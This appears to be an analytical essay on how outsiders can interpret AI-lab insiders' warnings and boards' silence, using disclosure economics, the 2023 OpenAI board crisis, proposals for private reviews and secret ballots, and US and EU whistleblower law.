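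An endorsement can also reduce trust in the endorser. In a 2023 experiment with more than 4,000 participants, the economist Floyd Zhang told a random group of Americans that the scientific journal Nature had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters who learned this trusted Nature much less and asked for fewer of its articles about vaccines, while opinions of the two candidates hardly changed. If members of one political camp come to see Anthropic as an opponent, they may dismiss a safety warning from an Anthropic employee regardless of the employee's access or motives, and may then ignore a later warning that could be better founded.

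Readers can also disagree without any such hostility, because they make different assumptions about how common an act is at dangerous and safe labs. Suppose two people both think there is a 20% chance that a lab is building something dangerous, and then a senior researcher there issues a warning. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly. The first thinks 30% of researchers at dangerous labs issue such warnings and 5% at safe ones, a ratio of 6, and moves to 60%. The second thinks warnings are marketing, equally common at both, and stays at 20%.

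Axios' reporters lean towards the first view. They had been talking to dozens of people inside the labs for months and found them "increasingly spooked", and they argue that it would be reckless to ignore people who can see unreleased models. These conversations are some evidence that the fear is sincere, since talking privately is a poor way to advertise, although staff know that a journalist may print what they say. They won't persuade a reader who thinks the employees are sincere but have talked one another into a panic. That reader would need to hear from a different kind of insider, such as an engineer who had publicly mocked fears about AI, had no shares in any lab, and changed their mind after running the tests.

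## What leaders' silence reveals, and how reasons can be checked without publication

Outsiders study signatures, resignations and share prices because leaders rarely publish their evidence. If a board had proof that its chief executive was lying, one would expect the board to disclose it, so many people take silence to mean that there is none. Economists worked out in the early 1980s when that inference is sound, and soon afterwards when it fails.

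### Why silence can give weak evidence away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but may not lie. A rational buyer who hears nothing concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. A seller with any apples therefore does best to reveal the number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who may hide facts but not misreport them, and calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

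Economists call this process unraveling. Suppose a board's evidence for a dismissal is equally likely to be weak, moderate or strong. An outsider who saw the evidence would put the chance that the dismissal was justified at 10%, 40% or 90%, and the board wants that figure to be as high as possible. If every board kept quiet, outsiders would use the average, about 47%. A board with strong evidence therefore shows it to get 90%. The average for the remaining boards is then 25%, so a board with moderate evidence shows it too, to get 40%. Only boards with weak evidence stay silent, so outsiders should put the chance at 10% when a board says nothing.

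Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest of those. A board that has a lot of evidence but issues only a short press release is in a similar position to the salesman. If it gives three examples of deception, outsiders should assume that the examples it left out are no worse than the mildest of the three.

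### When silence means something else

The argument needs evidence that leaders can show at no cost. In a Stanford lecture, Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* works through what happens when showing it costs an amount c. Boards then disclose only if their evidence is stronger than some threshold T, where

T − c = the average strength of evidence below T.

If strength is spread evenly from 0 to 100, boards below the threshold T have an average strength of T/2, so T is twice the disclosure penalty c. If c is 20 points, every board below 40 stays quiet, and the silent boards have an average strength of 20. If c is 50 or more, no board discloses, so outsiders learn nothing from silence.

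Leaders may also stay silent because they have nothing they can show. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers withhold facts whose disclosure would not hurt the business. In one of the paper's two theories, as Smith presents it, some managers have no information and can't prove it, so managers with bad news can stay silent and pass for uninformed. Smith points out that the same reasoning applies to managers who are informed but can't credibly convey what they know.

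Suppose there are 60 boards, 20 each with strong, moderate and weak evidence, and half of each group can't show it. The ten boards with strong evidence and the ten with moderate evidence that can show it do so. The other 40 stay silent, including all 20 with weak evidence. A silent board's dismissal then has a 38% chance of having been justified, compared with 10% if every board could show its evidence. If only a tenth of boards couldn't, the chance would be 19%. How much outsiders should hold silence against a board therefore depends on how common they think such obstacles are.

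| Conditions | Boards that show their evidence | Chance the dismissal was justified, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| Showing evidence is free | Strong and moderate | 10% |
| It costs a board as much as losing 35 points of outsiders' confidence | Strong | 25% |
| It costs as much as losing 70 points | None | 47% |
| It is free, but half of boards can't show anything | Strong and moderate boards that can | 38% |
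| It is free, except that strong evidence is too dangerous to show | None | 47% |

In the last case, boards with moderate evidence could publish it without any direct penalty, and outsiders would give them 40%. They stay silent because outsiders then can't tell them from boards with strong evidence, and give them 47%.

People may not infer bad news from silence even when they should. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment with a simple disclosure game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as theory predicts, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. Outsiders get hardly any feedback about labs, so they may not be sceptical enough when a lab says nothing about a safety test. OpenAI's staff were sceptical of the board's silence in November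 2023, though many had other reasons to distrust the board.

### What disclosure costs a lab

A board that accuses a named executive of dishonesty risks a lawsuit. Truth is a defence to defamation in the United States, but proving it takes time and money, and investors' lawyers can use whatever the board publishes. Evidence about an executive's conduct also tends to come from people who still work at the lab. A quoted message can identify the person who received it even if the board removes the name.

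When a model is dangerous, the main harms from disclosure are different. A detailed account of how a model broke into a server helps future attackers. It may also help rivals, who would learn what the lab's training methods can achieve. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of a firm's cash flows, and much of what a lab knows about its best model fits that definition.

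Smith mentions a common criticism of the cost model, that it assumes disclosure does the same harm whatever the news is. At a lab, the harm probably rises with the danger, because the most alarming test results are the most useful to an attacker. That is close to the last case in the table, where outsiders learn nothing from silence. They can at least check whether the reason given for withholding something fits the decision. Security is a good reason to withhold the details of a hacking test, but a poor one for refusing to say what a chief executive told the directors.

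Some leaders can show outsiders the facts but not what the facts mean. Dutta and Trueman (2002) model such a manager, who is unsure how investors will interpret a disclosure, and find that this uncertainty changes what the manager reveals. Similarly, a safety team might hesitate to publish a test result that looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the model normally behaves.

If lawmakers punish leaders for withholding evidence, leaders may disclose less. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes damages to buyers for hiding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often as the damages or the chance of getting caught increases. A likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more when the seller keeps quiet. The public would get no compensation from a secretive lab, so the result may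 not apply to AI labs.

### Whether the OpenAI board's silence was damning

The case against the directors is strongest for the Monday of the crisis. On Friday they might have thought that one sentence of explanation was enough. By Monday they stood to lose the staff, the company and their own seats, so they had much more reason to show strong evidence, but they still gave no example. They had already taken much of the legal risk by publicly accusing Altman of a lack of candour. They could also have given an example without publishing the whole file. Toner's later complaint about Altman's ownership of the startup fund, for instance, would apparently not have exposed any employee who had confided in them.

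In the directors' defence, much of their evidence came from Sutskever and Murati. Murati was running the company that weekend and would have to work for Altman again if he won. Toner later testified that there was no single cause, which suggests that the directors were relying on a pattern. A single example from a pattern can look petty, and Altman's supporters would have attacked whichever one the board chose. This is the problem Dutta and Trueman describe, where the facts alone don't show how to interpret them.

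An outsider who applied Grossman's reasoning strictly would have wrongly concluded from the board's silence that it had no evidence. It later emerged that Sutskever had written a memo and others had gathered documents. People still dispute whether this evidence was strong enough. The silence was some evidence that the directors' case would not persuade a hostile audience, but much stronger evidence that they had not decided in advance what they could say and to whom.

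### Letting someone else look

Directors who can't publish their evidence can often show it to someone privately. In the three-level example, a 35-point penalty for publishing keeps a board with moderate evidence silent. If a confidential review reduces the penalty to 5 points, that board gets 35% by accepting the review and 25% by staying silent, so only boards with weak evidence refuse. Outsiders should therefore be more suspicious of leaders who refuse every private check than of leaders who only refuse to publish.

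| Who checks | What they and the public see | Who chooses them | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law firm, with only a summary published | Lawyers see documents and interview witnesses; the public sees a few conclusions | Usually the board | The client sets the question and controls the summary |
| A law firm, with its report published | The public also sees the reasoning | Usually the board | Witnesses say less, and opponents use the report in lawsuits |
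| A regulator or court | Officials, a judge or a jury see what the law lets them demand; the public may hear some of it | The law | It is slow and may answer a different question |
| A few trusted staff | They see the file in confidence; the public hears their verdict | Leaders or colleagues | Leaders pick friends, someone leaks, or colleagues put pressure on them |

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed OpenAI's 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that nobody had released a written report of the review, though many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings, but someone involved disputed that. Outsiders can still draw an inference from the wording the board published. The new board supported Altman, so it had good reason to publish the most favourable true statement it could. If the lawyers had found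 his conduct blameless, the board would probably have said so, but it said instead that the conduct "did not mandate removal". Lawyers write cautiously, so this wording is only moderate evidence that they did not find him blameless.

A full report would let readers see whether the reviewers had weighed the evidence sensibly, but witnesses who expect publication may hold back. As a compromise, the board could promise before the review starts to publish a summary written by the reviewers, so that it can't decide what to release after learning the result. The dismissed executive could also help choose the firm, since a finding against the executive is more convincing from reviewers the executive accepted.

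The great advantage of courts is that the lab doesn't choose them. Musk's lawsuit produced sworn testimony and confirmed that Sutskever's memo existed, which OpenAI's summary had not done. But the testimony came more than two years after the dismissal. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said existential risk was outside the scope of the trial, and the jury decided the case on whether Musk had sued in time. A regulator could act faster. On the day of a dismissal, a board might ask officials to read its file and confirm only that the documents exist and match the public accusation. Officials would need to be willing, and if the accusation involved a dangerous model, they would also need people who understand the tests.

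A staff briefing is the quickest of these checks and the most effective at stopping a cascade. One well-informed colleague can break a cascade if others know what that colleague has seen. But long cascades proved hard to break in laboratory experiments, so leaders should brief staff before a letter circulates. Because everyone in the briefing reads the same file, five people vouching for it provide little more evidence than one.

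Pressure is the bigger threat to this method. A researcher who tells 700 angry colleagues that the board was right may lose friends and, if the board is removed, their job. The briefed staff could vote in secret and publish only a joint verdict. It would also help if employees elected this panel before any dispute began, because leaders who choose one during a crisis will be tempted to pick people who already agree with them.

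### Asking insiders before they copy one another

A secret ballot discourages preference falsification. It also prevents copying if everyone votes at the same time, because there are no earlier choices to see. If each voter has an independent signal that is right 70% of the time, a majority of 21 voters is right 97% of the time, compared with 84% for a cascade of any length.

But a secret ballot can't supply evidence that the voters lack. If employees know nothing about a board's reasons, 700 votes on those reasons are only guesses, and if everybody has heard the same rumour, they amount to a single guess. Secrecy also doesn't remove payoff externalities, because an employee who fears that the company will collapse can still vote for whatever would save it.

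The ballot should therefore ask two separate questions, one about whether the decision was justified and one about what should happen next. Sutskever could then have answered that the accusations were sound but that Altman should come back anyway to save the company. Voters should also say what evidence they have seen, so that outsiders can compare the answers of people who ran a test with those of people who only read about it. In a very small group this endangers secrecy, since a unanimous result from four evaluators reveals how each of them voted. An outside body should count the votes. A lab would need to arrange this in advance, because the crisis of 2023 was over in five days.

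A public letter would similarly be more informative if it recorded each signer's access. Signers could tick one of three boxes: saw the evidence, worked with the people or the model involved, or know only what is public. Few of the 745 people who signed the OpenAI letter could honestly have ticked the first box for the board's complaints. Colleagues deciding whether to sign could then see how few signers had seen the evidence, which makes a cascade of signatures less likely to start and easier to stop. The boxes don't relieve pressure to sign, but someone who signs out of solidarity can leave the first box empty, so that box stays informative. A few people may exaggerate their access, but for some decisions the company could check their answers against its records of who opened which files. The main drawback is that ticking the first box can expose a confidential source.

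Organisers can also collect names privately and release them all together. Employees then can't follow a running count when deciding whether to sign, although friends will still ask one another what they did. The method works best for people who fear management. If the organisers promise to publish nothing until they have 600 names, an employee who would otherwise wait for 500 others can safely sign first. It does less for people who fear their colleagues, because everyone can see who is missing once the list appears. Outsiders also never hear about letters that were abandoned at 40 names, so organisers should announce the attempt, or at least report how many people they asked.

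### Whistleblowers and the law

All these methods need cooperation from leaders or a large group of colleagues. A whistleblower can act alone, and a regulator who receives their report can demand the documents. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

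California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, goes further than any other US rule specific to AI. It bars developers from retaliating against employees who report catastrophic risks, but only protects those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Sayidali and colleagues put the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The law probably covers an evaluator who ran a dangerous test, but may well not cover an executive who tells the board that the chief executive misled it about a safety review.

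The U.S. has no single federal whistleblower law. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger, applies only to government employees, while private-sector protections mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. The Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill Republican Chuck Grassley introduced with senators from both parties, would extend the danger standard to people who work on AI. Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026), which listed the bill as still in committee in June 2026.

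That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In mid-October there were still two versions of that bill, one passed by the full House and one by the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Congress could also weaken California's rules. A bipartisan House draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The courts could have to decide whether that would suspend the whistleblower part of SB 53.

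The EU's AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports that a company has broken the Act. The directive protects workers in private companies, including those who reasonably suspect a breach and turn out to be wrong. Like most American whistleblower law, it focuses on breaches of rules, so it may not help someone who reports a serious danger that no rule forbids. It is also unclear whether the directive would help an engineer employed in San Francisco.

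With whistleblower protection, insiders have less to lose and will act on weaker suspicions, so each warning shows less conviction. This matters less when a regulator can examine the evidence than when the public knows only that an insider gave a warning. Even with protection, colleagues may stop speaking to the whistleblower.

Retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but a tribunal could compare the dates, the complaints and how the company had treated similar accusations.

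A safe channel also makes silence more informative. Suppose ten insiders have seen a model's test results and decide independently whether to report a danger. Without protection, each has a 10% chance of reporting a real danger and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. The chance that nobody reports anything is 35% if the danger is real and 90% if it isn't, so silence is about 0.4 times as likely when there is a danger as when there isn't. If protection raises the two reporting rates to 40% and 5%, that ratio falls to about 0.01. The public would benefit only if the regulator published the number of reports it received, even when that number was zero.
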